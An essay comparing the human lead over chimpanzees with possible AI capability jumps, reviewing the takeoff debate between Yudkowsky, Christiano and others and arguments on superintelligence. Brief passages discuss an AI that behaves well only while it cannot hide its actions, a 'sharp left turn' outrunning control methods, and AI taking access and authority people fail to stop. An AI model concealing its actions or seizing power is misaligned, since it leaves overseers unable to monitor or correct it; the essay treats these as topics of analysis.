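In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees, and children aged three and four. The box had three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. The first stage required sliding a door, the second pressing a button to slide it further, and the third turning a dial to slide it further still.

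After 30 hours with each of four groups, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage and four more had reached the second. No capuchin reached the last stage in 53 hours. The children had only two and a half hours, but in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the last stage. Children told one another what to do, copied one another's actions and sometimes gave away their rewards. Those who received more help of this kind got further. The chimpanzees and capuchins did hardly any of these things.

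The experiment fits the ratchet explanation well, but people designed the box, and the link between help and success is only a correlation. Children who were already good at the puzzle might also have paid the most attention to others. Chimpanzees who could get a reward at the first stage may have had less interest in finding a better one.

Two studies from 2024 make the boundary between humans and other animals less sharp. Edwin van Leeuwen, Sarah DeTemple and Daniel Haun gave chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a machine that dispensed peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and close the drawer. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and over the next three months 14 others learned from them how to work the machine.

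*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* describes a puzzle in which bees had to push one tab aside, without a reward, before they could push another to reach sugar water. Untrained colonies did not solve it in up to 24 days. To train demonstrators, the researchers had to temporarily reward the first step. Five of 15 bees that foraged alongside a trained demonstrator then learned both steps without that reward.

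These results make it hard to maintain, as some researchers had, that only humans can learn from others what they would not have invented alone. An animal might still have invented the technique if given more time. If an insect with about a million neurons can learn this way, the ability can't be what separates us from chimpanzees. But in both studies people supplied the invention, and the animals had to learn only one new technique. A ratchet also requires animals to keep the technique, improve it and pass on the improvement, many times over.

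*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews experiments in which chains of participants passed on tools, paper planes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could use teaching or language, and in groups that were larger or only partly connected. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes flew further over successive generations when each participant saw one earlier plane, and did not improve when participants saw two or four. The extra planes may have overloaded their memories. A large pool of teachers therefore helps only if learners can choose well among them, which may require some of the extra working memory that humans seem to have.

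### How the explanations fit together

More neurons, language and accumulated knowledge are compatible explanations. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists language, shared attention and an understanding of what others are thinking among the things that made human copying more accurate. Larger brains can store more techniques, and having more techniques to store makes a larger brain worth the energy it uses. The three may have driven one another for two million years, so it may make no sense to ask what share of the result each caused.

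The order of events helps to separate the effects of brains, language and accumulated knowledge. Accumulated knowledge best explains farming, writing and science, which came long after the brain had reached its present size. It can't explain by itself why a human child can learn physics and a chimpanzee brought up by people can't. That difference must come from brains, language or both. So each person probably has a large mental advantage over an ape, but one far smaller than the difference between a space programme and nut-cracking stones.

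### What happens above a threshold

If the ratchet explanation is broadly right, a small change in the brain could have had enormous effects without making any individual much more intelligent. Epidemics behave similarly. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak dies away. In the standard model, raising that number to 1.1 lets the disease eventually infect about 18% of a large population. Raising it from 3.0 to 3.2 increases the total only from 94% to 95%.

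A large effect from one small change therefore doesn't imply that the next small change will have a similar effect. Henrich's formula has only one critical number of learners for each skill, so the change from losing the skill to building on it happens only once. Above that number, every tenfold increase in learners adds the same amount, 2.3β, to the improvement per generation. More people, or slightly better copying, would still bring harder skills within reach.

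These models leave out a lot, including writing, which lets people learn from the dead, and any change that would make individuals much better at inventing things. These omitted factors could create further thresholds. Some writers think humans have already crossed the last threshold and can, given enough time, understand anything that can be understood. The models don't support either view, because they describe how a population keeps what its members have discovered and don't address how much a mind could discover.

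## Whether the human case shows that AI capability can jump

People debating AI takeoff often discuss the human case. If a few million years of evolution and a brain a few times larger were enough for an ape's descendants to reach the moon, perhaps a modest improvement to an AI could also have enormous effects. Whether this follows depends on why humans became so capable and whether the same causes apply to AI development.

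### What Yudkowsky infers

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the most detailed version of the argument. He asks how much better a mind gets for each unit of effort put into improving it. If each gain took ten times as much effort as the one before, an AI that tried to improve itself would soon stall. He thinks human evolution makes this unlikely.

Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but writes that this "tells us very little", because most of the difference is probably in how the brain works. He thinks evolution would have produced humans much sooner if enlarging an ape's brain had been enough, since organs can change size quickly under strong selection. The size figure does show that human intelligence didn't require a brain a hundred times larger than a chimpanzee's.

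Yudkowsky learns more from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking were of little value, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy for something else. But hominid brains grew, so Yudkowsky concludes that extra brain became more valuable as brains became better designed. (Economists describe a similar effect in lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light.) However, the fossils show only that brains grew. Yudkowsky has to assume that they also became better designed, although this is likely.

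His other evidence is timing. By his dates, the evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. If each advance had been much harder than the last, the later stage should have taken longer. One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become far stronger, so that more evolution took place in less time.

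Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearers' fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. With a 0.03% advantage, the chance is 0.06% and the time is 87,500 generations, or about two million years for humans. So if each improvement to the brain had brought only a tiny advantage, brains would hardly have improved at all. He concedes that if early humans preferred clever mates, as the sceptic in his 2008 dialogue suggested, people with slightly better brains could have had many more children without being much better at anything else.

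All this supports the claim that improving a mind had not become drastically harder by the time evolution reached humans. It doesn't show that AI capability will jump, or rise much faster than earlier progress would suggest. Yudkowsky's argument for a jump relies on feedback. Humans have never been able to use their discoveries to redesign their own brains, but an AI might use its discoveries to redesign itself.

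He illustrates feedback with a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, each neutron produces k new ones on average. If k is 0.999, a single neutron starts a chain that averages 1,000 neutrons and then dies out. If k is 1.001, the number of neutrons keeps growing. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started in Chicago in December 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late ones, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

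Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, and the example of Fermi's pile shows only that a smooth change in one quantity can produce an abrupt change in another. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile, and people who forecast AI lack a comparable understanding of it.

Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, since evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and under two million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. But AI developers have not followed evolution's route. A language model can write an essay and has never had to find food or recognise a relative, so nobody can say when AI passed *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky allowed for a different route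 in a footnote, where he wrote that a long delay would suggest engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, expects what he calls a slow takeoff, though it is slow only compared with the one Yudkowsky expects. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, a rate the world economy has never come close to. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

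Christiano dealt with the human case in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, quotes the passage in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and calls it the changing selection pressures argument. It has four steps:

1. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants in its present circumstances. It did not favour chimpanzees that were better at technology, science or building up culture, so chimpanzees are not a failed attempt at these things.
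2. We should therefore not be surprised if simple changes would make a chimpanzee much better at them.
3. Once these abilities began to help early humans survive, selection started to favour them, and they improved quickly.
4. AI developers select for usefulness the whole time. They will make any simple change that helps as soon as they can, while their systems are still weak, so usefulness should rise earlier and more smoothly.

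Christiano adds that selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even though the group gains a great deal.

Alexander compares evolution, as this account describes it, to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a jump can happen only if the managers had ignored sales. Lenski's bacteria lend the argument some support, since *E. coli* evolved the ability to live on citrate far sooner when researchers selected for it directly.

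### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length in writing. Yudkowsky's main point was that no animal could have been selected separately for every skill needed to build a nuclear power plant. Early humans were selected for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same kind of brain could later do nuclear physics. He argued that since evolution can add only a few genes in a few million years, a fairly small change in design must have produced a very wide range of abilities. He thinks this shows what is possible for minds, whatever evolution was selecting for.

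The blog post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a related argument by treating intelligence as height on a landscape. If evolution moves only in small steps, a sudden gain in height means that the ground is steep there. A climber who always takes the steepest way up is more likely to meet cliffs than one who wanders. By this reasoning, developers who select for intelligence directly could get more jumps than evolution did. A commenter replied that on Christiano's account, evolution wandered until recently, then climbed steadily once intelligence became advantageous. A steady climb over a few million years can look like a cliff when compared with the whole history of life.

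How sudden the human rise looks depends on the starting date. Alexander starts 500 million years ago and matches the period since then to the history of AI since 1955, a comparison he calls forced. On that scale, the seven million years since the chimpanzee and human lines split equal about one year, and the 300,000 years since brains reached their present size equal about two weeks. Nearly all human technology appeared in those two weeks, so the steepest part of the human rise provides little evidence about how steeply capability depends on the design of a brain.

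Yudkowsky also argues that an almost complete version of something may achieve much less than the complete one. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of the effect on the world. Similarly, he suggests that no cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano can counter that chess programs improved steadily for decades. Alexander calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and he came away persuaded that the chimpanzee example should not be given much weight.

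Yudkowsky argues that even if AI capability rises smoothly, its effects may change suddenly. For years, regulations could keep a useful AI from building houses or driving cars, but they would not restrain an AI powerful enough to ignore them. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to behave well, but it would lose that reason once it could hide everything.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Christiano expects AI to become general, meaning able to learn almost anything, while it is still much weaker than a human. Yudkowsky calls this very plausible, but he thinks developers could then multiply its computing power by a hundred much faster than evolution could enlarge a brain. He adds that it might already have skills, such as writing code, that primates lacked when they first began to think deeply. Christiano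 replies that the industry will have spent so much by then that nobody will be able to increase computing power a hundredfold easily.

If today's language models count as general, generality arrived in a weak form and improved over several years, as Christiano expected. If they don't, the change Yudkowsky has in mind is still to come, and we can't yet test his prediction against experience.

Christiano also argued that when a faster process overtakes a slower one, as culture overtook genetic evolution, it should do so when their speeds are equal, not when it is already vastly faster. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history the two had been equally fast. Toolmakers made similar stone handaxes for more than a million years while their brains slowly grew, which suggests that culture at first changed about as slowly as anatomy. This favours Christiano, although tools that rotted away may have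 changed faster.

### Ngo's two questions

Ngo tested Christiano's reply by asking whether any simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. He put the chance of a yes at 50% for the first question and 30% for the second, while warning that both were very hard to define. He thought Christiano's reply required both answers to be yes, which would have a 15% chance if they were independent. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the questions cover only a small part of what matters.

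He considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching:

| Explanation | Ngo's estimate that it matters most | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| These skills are not very useful without near-human thinking and social skills | 40% | Their value could rise abruptly once other skills are good enough |
| They would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% | Developers who do select for them could avoid the delay |
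| They are too complex to evolve without near-human thinking and social skills | 15% | They could appear quickly once other skills are in place |

Ngo therefore gave 55% to explanations on which AI could improve abruptly even if developers aimed at usefulness from the start. He based the 40% partly on Lewis and Laland's finding that slightly more accurate copying can make culture far more valuable. He gave the other 45% to the explanation that best fits Christiano's reply, which is that selection on individuals may not favour language, because language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and the listener risks being deceived. Ngo doubted this explanation because animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite such obstacles, usually starting among relatives. He still gave it so much weight mainly because he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees with useful cultural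 skills within a few thousand years.

Ngo bases his low estimate for developers on the history of science. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Developers also rely on an automatic training process whose results they don't fully understand, and they may select for whatever is easiest to measure. Ngo suspects that without having seen cultural learning, nobody would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee.

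If ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects, an overlooked idea matters more as computers improve. An idea that would add ten units of performance today would add a thousand once computers are a hundred times as powerful. But if ideas mostly substitute for computing power, growth in computing makes up for the delay in finding them. Ngo was unsure which is closer to the truth. He also gave a reason to expect smoother progress. An AI can be useful long before it is complete because people can do what it does badly, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself.

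Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments to Ngo's framing of the problem. He wrote that simple changes must have existed, or humans could not have evolved. Evolution missed them because it wasn't selecting for culture, not because it searched badly. Shah would expect smooth progress in AI even if people searched as badly as evolution does, as long as they kept judging AIs by their usefulness. He imagined a physicist who takes up abstract algebra for work on general relativity and learns it unusually fast because of years spent doing physics. Nobody would say that the physicist had been overlooking algebra, even though a graph of their skill at it would show a jump.

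Ngo replied with a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys' rise would be much smoother than ours, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt.

Shah is right that what a process selects for is a separate question from how well it searches. But selecting for something doesn't guarantee that it will increase smoothly. Fermi's team wanted a self-sustaining reaction from the start, but they still didn't have one when 56 of the pile's 57 layers were in place.

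### A bottleneck that AI training may not share

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope goes further than Christiano. He thinks culture completely explains the human jump and that AI developers have nothing comparable left to gain. A "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and outrun the methods for controlling it.

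Animals learn throughout their lives, but in most species nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, and only their genes pass to the next generation. Pope roughly estimates that if a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while the genes go through one round of selection. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Adjustments to a brain and changes in genes are hardly the same unit, so the number means little, but culture is certainly far faster. Once humans could pass on enough of what they knew, progress was bound to speed up, even if no individual brain had suddenly improved.

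AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They usually train each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than earlier ones that little is lost. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used about 11% as much as the latest. Language models also start with a vast written record to learn from, which the first apes that were good at imitation didn't have.

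This is a strong reason not to expect the same jump again. But Pope goes too far in concluding that, because we know the cause of the human jump and it doesn't apply to AI, we can learn nothing from evolution about how fast AI will develop. Accumulated knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap between a chimpanzee raised by people and a human child, so something about individual brains changed too. Pope holds that the abilities of individual brains improved smoothly, but we can't tell from fossils how well an individual reasoned.

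AI may also have similar but smaller bottlenecks. Most language models don't change their connection strengths while people use them, so what a model works out in one conversation is lost unless someone saves it or uses it for later training. Nobody knows how much developers would gain by removing that limit.

Yudkowsky had considered much of Pope's objection ten years earlier. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he grants that if the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, nobody can cross it twice. But he thinks humans may be barely over it. People pass on what they know slowly and imperfectly, while AIs might transfer whole skills and make thousands of copies of their best thinker.

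He then raises the best objection to his own point, that going from sharing no knowledge to sharing 1% may matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. A thousand people who share a little could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but even if they shared everything, they might not outdo a hundred million who share a little. He answers that the printing press seems to have brought greater gains than writing, which came earlier. The press is a fair example of a later improvement in sharing that had large effects, but those effects took centuries to appear.

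Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks AIs could speed up AI research, or collect data that teaches them new skills. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

### Genes stay put and ideas leak

In a comment under *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson wrote that genes for better brains could not cross from early humans to chimpanzees, while ideas spread among people. This suggests another difference between the human case and AI. AI researchers publish papers, change employers and study their competitors' products, and even when a method is secret, others can learn that the result is possible.

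The protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 is a good example, and Yudkowsky uses it himself. Its accuracy shocked specialists in late 2020, and he credits DeepMind with being the only company able to combine so many pieces. But by the following summer, David Baker's laboratory had published a program that was nearly as accurate, based partly on what DeepMind had said publicly about its method.

Leaks make it harder for one developer to pull far ahead of the others. They do much less to prevent a sudden jump in AI as a whole, because an idea that reaches every company within a few months could let all of them advance abruptly. Hanson's point is therefore more about who would control a powerful AI than about how suddenly it would appear.

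Species barriers can't explain the human lead by themselves either. Yudkowsky points out that millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of all the rest. Genes for poison cross between species no more easily than genes for brains, so something else must explain why one species pulled so far ahead in intelligence. He takes this as evidence that improving a mind did not get much harder. Culture explains the lead at least as well, since people can build on one another's discoveries, while poisonous animals have no similar way to improve their poison.

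### The record to late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each AI model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 before. The rate then held steady. Epoch's figures from September 2026 put it at 14 points a year since September 2024, and OpenAI's models gained about 16 points a year between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026.

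The index sped up in the same year that developers began to sell models that reason at length before answering. If these models caused the speedup, a simple and powerful idea made progress faster without making the score jump.

This is closer to what Christiano expected, but it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who makes few predictions about the period before a jump. Suppose two years of steady progress was 90% likely if Christiano is right and 60% likely if Yudkowsky is. Someone who started at 50% for each should then give Christiano a 60% chance of being right. In 2021, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could hardly say other people had been taken by surprise without making predictions of his own.

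Christiano also predicted that coding assistants would start out bad, improve gradually, and speed up programming very significantly before AI transformed the world. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. These are the company's own figures, and the share of code Claude writes doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI has made AI research much faster, the capability index doesn't show it yet.

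A jump could still follow a steady rise in an index. In a simple average of fifty tests, one ability could go from nothing to perfect and raise the average by only two points. Equal proportional gains may also have very different effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society.

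The Chicago reactor is a real example of a jump. As Fermi's team pulled out the control rod in stages, the neutron count rose each time and then levelled off, until the last time, when it kept climbing. Someone who had only the graph could reasonably have expected it to level off again. A physicist could have made a better prediction, because the count is proportional to 1/(1 − k) when k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is below 1. The count grows tenfold as k goes from 0.9 to 0.99, and tenfold again as k reaches 0.999, so its reciprocal falls visibly towards zero as k approaches the threshold of 1.

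For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a measure of how much each improvement speeds up the next. In 2021 Christiano described how AI might double the speed of AI research, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, every later doubling would fit within a year of the first. If each doubling took longer than the one before, this runaway growth would not happen. We can't tell from a capability index that has risen by about 15 points a year which of these would happen once AI does most of the research.

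## Whether AI could exceed humans as humans exceed chimpanzees

How fast AI improves is a separate question from how far it could go. AI might take a century to overtake us and still end up as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, or it might overtake us in a week and stop just above the best humans.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks intelligence could go far beyond the human level. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as excerpted on the quotation site organism.earth, he calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were well adapted to it. If our ancestors' intelligence rose slowly until it was just enough to start a civilization, they would have started one before natural selection could add much more.

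Even if Bostrom is right that humans are near the minimum intelligence needed for civilization, the maximum possible intelligence could be slightly above ours or far above it. The first plane was close to the worst plane that could fly, and much better ones followed, but the first person to draw a circle with a peg and string did it nearly as well as anyone ever will. Bostrom also assumes that early humans had no civilization because they weren't intelligent enough, but they may have been intelligent enough long before they had the knowledge or the climate for it.

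### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky illustrates the same idea with a line he draws in his talks. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He contrasts this with the scale that everyday experience suggests, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He argues that all people have brains with the same parts, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the idiot.

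The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky would instead put a computer the size of Jupiter there. He admits that his examples of such minds come from science fiction, and that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy.

He also has some evidence from real brains. A person needs full concentration, and trillions of connections between neurons, to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. A pocket calculator does it instantly with a tiny fraction of the parts. Evolution shaped the brain for other work, such as hunting deer and arguing over how to share the meat.

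Machines also avoid several physical limits on brains. Signals in a computer travel at about 200 million metres per second, roughly 1.7 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals, which travel at about 120 metres per second. A computer can be as large as a warehouse, whereas the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. Engineers can copy a trained program in minutes, but a human expert takes decades to train and eventually dies. The researcher Kaj Sotala adds that a digital mind can move to more powerful hardware, while people cannot drastically upgrade their brains.

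Bostrom imagines a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as a real one. It would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes, and he says it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, though presumably not one that required long physical experiments. The speed of light would limit much larger minds. Distant parts of a computer the size of Jupiter could not exchange information quickly, because light takes nearly half a second to cross the planet, while a fast nerve signal can cross a brain in about a thousandth of a second.

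*Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, which the research project AI Impacts published as an extract from Bostrom's book, begins by comparing humans with apes. Bostrom writes that minor changes in brain volume and wiring had major consequences, and that the far greater changes possible in machines will probably have even more profound ones. The second claim doesn't follow if the human brain crossed a threshold that matters only once. The physical limits are good evidence that a mind could be much faster and larger than ours, but it is unclear how much such a mind could do that we can't.

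### Steps that happen only once

Vinding thinks that nothing AI does can match the human lead over chimpanzees, because humans gained that lead by acquiring two abilities they had entirely lacked. The first is symbolic language, with which they can represent and develop ideas about things they have never seen. The second is the ability to improve on the technology they inherit. A species can get better at either, but it can acquire each only once. For example, physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could only refine their predictions. Nor could it discover evolution by natural selection, because biologists already have.

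He quotes two writers who conclude that advanced minds would not be incomprehensible to us. Hanson argues that goldfish don't understand people because goldfish can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans have several sciences of mind that would apply to a much wider range of minds than our own. The technologist Ramez Naam says he could calculate how much computing a computer built around an entire star could do over the star's lifetime and how long its messages would take to reach another star, but no chimpanzee knows anything comparable about us.

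This is a real difference between our position and a chimpanzee's, but someone can know the limits on a system and still be unable to predict or resist what it does within them. For example, a beginner who knows the rules of chess knows every move a grandmaster is allowed to make, but will still lose to one.

Chimpanzees pass on nut-cracking, and bonobos combine calls in ways that affect their meaning, so the zeros in Vinding's account are not quite zeros either. Vinding could reply that only humans crossed the point at which knowledge accumulates, and that this step cannot be repeated. That seems right, but there may be other steps. An AI that could copy skills directly between minds, or repeatedly redesign itself, would have gone from zero to one by Vinding's own standard, since no human can do either. No one knows whether those steps would matter as much as language did, but the importance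 of language would also have been hard to predict before it existed.

Increasing the use of something can matter as much as starting to use it. One of Vinding's examples is energy. People once used only the energy in their food, and now they use about 600 quintillion joules a year, some 20 times what they get from food. The Sun gives off more energy in one second than people would use in 600,000 years at that rate. Capturing more of it would be what Vinding calls a merely quantitative difference, but it could be far larger than the step from food to fuel.

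### Universal but slow

The physicist David Deutsch has a more general reason to doubt that anything could exceed us as we exceed apes. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Life Intelligence Consciousness*, he is convinced that the human brain has evolved a universal reasoning capability, and that nobody yet knows how it works. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained.

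The idea resembles a result about computers. With enough memory and time, a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can. Engineers can make such a universal machine faster or give it more memory, but they can't add to the kinds of programs it can run. If human minds have a similar property, which Deutsch calls universality, then an AI could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we can add to our own with paper and computers.

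Mathematicians can prove that a computer is universal, but nobody has given a comparable proof that human understanding is universal. A person's ability to carry out any program by hand doesn't prove this. Given enough time, a clerk could work through a chess program with pencil and paper and beat the world champion without knowing why any of the moves were good. Understanding an explanation is also easier than finding it, as with general relativity, which many students now understand but very few of them would have thought of.

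Even if Deutsch is right, the clerk's speed still matters. At one operation per second, he would need 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to do what the fastest supercomputers do in a second. A problem that humans could solve only after the Sun has died is different in theory from one that chimpanzees could never solve, but the difference doesn't help anyone who needs the solution. Memory raises the same difficulty. A mathematician might be able to check every step in a proof of ten million pages, but reading it once would take 114 years at two minutes a page and eight hours a day.

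Deutsch can answer that people would use the supercomputer too, and would then share its speed. This is a good answer when a person decides what to calculate and can interpret the result. It is weaker when the machine does both and the person only receives the conclusion, because the person then benefits from the machine's ability without having it.

On some problems, however, speed helps less than one might expect, which partly supports Deutsch. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves. A program that examined every possibility would need 35 times as much computing to look one move further ahead, so a millionfold increase would let it look fewer than four moves further. Much planning has this structure. A very fast mind would gain most where it could find a shortcut or divide the work into independent parts. So even if universality is true, the practical gap between humans and AI could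 be anywhere from modest to enormous, depending on the problem.

### How wide the human range is

Hofstadter's complaint was about the distance between the idiot and Einstein. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that this distance is large. In 1957 William Shockley found that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

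Machines also took a long time to cross the human range in several games. A checkers program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but no program beat the second-highest-rated player ever until 1994. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, programs went from the level of a weak champion to beyond the best human in only two or three years, but AI Impacts did not examine how far below a weak champion an ordinary contestant would be.

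Yudkowsky puts the idiot next to Einstein because their brains are built alike. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains why this doesn't settle how far apart their abilities are. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars with the same design. Some can do hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely move because a part is broken. Mending a fuel tank might take only an afternoon, even if it took two centuries to invent the first rocket car. The similarity between the cars therefore doesn't imply that someone building one from scratch will soon reach hundreds of miles an hour after reaching two.

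People may differ for a similar reason. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people's brains will always work less well than the shared design allows. The size of this variation depends on how often mutations occur, how harmful they are and how strongly selection acts against them, but not necessarily on how hard it would be to improve the design.

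A wide range of human ability does not show how far above it AI could go. AI Impacts says it does not consider how far above human level intelligence could go, and Grace wrote in the comments under her essay that she thinks AI far beyond human abilities is likely. Hofstadter may have been right that Einstein is far above the village idiot, and Yudkowsky may also have been right that Einstein is far from the top of the scale. Estimating how much room there is above us requires a task for which somebody knows roughly what perfect performance would be.

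### The room above the best chess player

Vinding uses chess to consider how far AI could exceed humans. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. A player rated d points below an opponent should score a fraction 1/(1 + 10<sup>d/400</sup>) of the available points, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. An early beginner is rated about 300, an expert is rated between 2000 and 2199, and Magnus Carlsen holds the human record at 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would be rated about 3600.

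At a gap of 700 points, the weaker player should score 1/(1 + 10<sup>1.75</sup>), or about 1.7%. With Vinding's exact figures, the gaps are:

| Players | Gap in Elo points | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (300) against Carlsen | 2,582 | 1 point in 2.9 million games |
| Expert (2100) against Carlsen | 782 | 1.1% |
| Carlsen against the best possible machine (3600) | 718 | 1.6% |

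The gap between Carlsen and perfection is therefore slightly smaller than the gap between him and an expert, and far smaller than the gap between him and a beginner. On Yudkowsky's scale, the gap between Carlsen and perfection should be the largest of the three.

The ceiling of 3600 is less certain than the other ratings. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan reached roughly this figure by measuring how much players at each level lose through mistakes, then extending the trend to a player who makes none. But he used an imperfect chess program to identify the mistakes, so a player who made none by its standard might be no better than the program. Some rating lists put the strongest programs above 3600, but those ratings come mostly from games between programs and may not match the human scale.

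But Vinding's comparison doesn't depend much on the exact ceiling. If the ceiling were 4000, Carlsen would expect to score only about 0.16% against perfect play, yet the rating gap between him and perfect play would still be less than half the gap between him and a beginner.

A more serious problem is that the rules limit how much better play can help. Chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so even a much stronger opponent can't beat someone who plays well enough to draw. In noughts and crosses, an extreme case, a careful seven-year-old can draw every game against any superintelligence, and the two would have equal ratings however much their intelligence differed. Differences in skill are easier to see when the rules give stronger players more scope. For example, a version of the program Leela Chess Zero has won fast games against grandmasters after starting without one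 of its knights.

Go seems to leave more room for superhuman play than chess does. In 2017 DeepMind gave a rating of 3,739 to the version of its program AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had a rating of 5,185. By the Elo formula, the older program should score about one point in 4,100 games against the newer one, and it lost all hundred games they played. Ratings based on matches between programs may exaggerate the difference, but AlphaGo Zero was plainly far stronger than a program that was itself stronger than one of the best human players.

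These games are counterexamples to the claim that human abilities always fall within a tiny range at the bottom of what is possible. They can't establish a limit on performance in tasks such as inventing machines or proving theorems, which have no perfect score and in which solving one problem often makes a harder one worth attempting.

### Human power and human tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for comparing power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, instead of intelligence. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge and tools, and they regard AI as another tool. They therefore compare AI with people who are using AI, and see no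 useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. But a capable system gains power only if people give it access and authority, or fail to stop it from taking them, and they think people can prevent this. On their account, even a very capable AI need never have the power over humans that humans have over chimpanzees.

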